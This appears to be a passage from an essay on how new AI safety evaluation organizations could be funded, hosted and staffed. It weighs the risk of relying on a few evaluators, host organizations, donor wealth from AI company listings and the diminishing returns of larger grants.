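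But growing the same few groups makes everyone depend on their judgment. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff also took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Suppose an evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a certain danger. Two independent evaluators would both miss it only 9% of the time, but two teams using METR's methods might both miss it nearly 30% of the time. Someone who wants a second opinion may therefore prefer a new organization, even if it is less skilled at first.

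New evaluators don't have to be startups. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a large consulting company, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Such companies already have lawyers, security staff and steady income. They may have fewer people who know how a model could deceive its testers, and Accenture presumably has other business with AI companies that it would not want to lose.

Hosting a team until it can operate independently has many of the attractions of expanding an existing organization, and can still produce a new one. A hosted team uses the host's payroll, security and reputation while it finds out whether its idea works. If the idea fails, the team can return to other work without having to close an organization. In the first section's terms, hosting should reduce w, the value of the work that founders give up.

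Security alone is a strong reason for a small evaluator to have a host organization. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with two founders and unreleased models to protect would be an easier target than METR.

But hosts need managers with spare time, and hosts tend to take on people who think like them. ARC doesn't appear to have published what hosting METR cost, so the salary for GovAI's job is the closest available indication of the cost. An incubator could work with hosts instead of competing with them, for example by placing each new team inside an established group for a year after the course ends.

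Large grants suit teams that already have a record. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood its $36 million in November 2025. It has also given increasing amounts to Epoch AI, another group that Rethink Priorities once sponsored. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The Howard Hughes investigators are the best evidence that generous funding helps proven scientists do more original work. That evidence can't help a funder choose among people who have no record yet, and someone had to take that risk on Redwood before it could qualify for $36 million.

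That grant would pay for more than 50 programmes at Catalyze's original budget of $635,000. This comparison understates the cost of incubation, because new organizations need money after the programme ends. If 50 programmes each launched ten organizations that each spent $500,000 a year, donors would have to provide $250 million a year. Those organizations would also need at least 500 founders.

### Money in 2026

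Established groups had little trouble raising money in 2026. METR received about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, and GovAI claims in a job advertisement that there is more funding for ambitious projects than ever before. In a review that Rethink Priorities commissioned, Dickens judged that technical safety research was already much better funded than policy work, though he hadn't tried to measure the difference. He also judged that many grantmakers were already looking for neglected ideas in technical safety.

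Donors expect far more funding. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, discussed the outlook in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). One estimate is that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new charitable wealth. If its owners gave away a tenth each year, that would be nearly $40 billion. Coefficient expected to give about $2 billion in 2026. Both sums cover all causes, so AI safety would get only part of each.

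Berger also said outside expertise like Redwood's clearly wouldn't exist without donors. He is probably right about Redwood, but he has an interest in saying so, since Coefficient helped start it. Governments have set up their own AI safety institutes, which Berger thinks have struggled to keep staff.

The new wealth rises and falls with the value of the companies that the evaluators examine. Stan argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI valuations. Anthropic's share price shows how unsteady such funding could be. Within a week of the company's November IPO, the shares fell below the offer price (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above it (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). A donor who gives away 10% of a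 holding each year could give about 45% more at the December price than at the offer price.

Falling share prices would be especially hard on new organizations, which have small reserves and few donors. The fall might also lead AI companies to cut their own safety work just when outside checks were most needed. Donors could reduce the risk to new organizations by selling shares early and committing several years of funding at once.

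METR refuses donations that come from employees of frontier AI companies, or are made at their direction, to protect its independence. This makes its reports more believable but excludes many of the people who are about to become rich. An Anthropic employee who wants to fund evaluation may therefore find it easier to support a new group with looser rules, and the public would have more reason to doubt that group's findings.

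Coefficient may also be lowering its standards as its budget grows. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in 2026 Coefficient halved the cost-effectiveness it requires, from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark. The post is about a gift to a global health charity, so it's only weak evidence of how Coefficient will treat AI safety founders.

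How much good the extra money can do depends on whether enough people can use it well. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which introduces a debate with Berger, asks whether donors can find "talented operators" to absorb it, and whether they are too obsessed with finding them. Suppose that 20 strong founders appear each year, each with a 20% chance of building an effective organization, that every other applicant has a 2% chance, and that funders always back the strongest founders first.

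| Organizations funded | Expected number effective |
|---|---|
| 15 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 4.2 |
| 60 | 4.8 |

Doubling funding to cover 30 organizations instead of 15 adds 1.2 effective ones. Doubling it again to cover 60 adds only 0.6 more, at twice the extra cost, because the strong founders already have funding. Real funders can't rank founders this well, so some of the money that strong teams needed would go to weak ones, and the harm from backing a bad organization would also grow.

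Money can increase the number of strong founders, however. Some experienced people who would never have answered Rethink Priorities' advertisement could be persuaded to start an organization by a year's salary, a guaranteed position to return to, or two years of funding in advance. More fellowships would also produce more researchers who might become founders, but that takes years.

The stock market listings may also help because employees who sell their shares will be able to live without a salary while they start an organization. Some of them know frontier models better than anyone outside the companies. Employees who want to start an evaluation organization would first have to deal with their own conflicts of interest. OpenAI's rules for embedded evaluators cover such conflicts and cooling-off periods.
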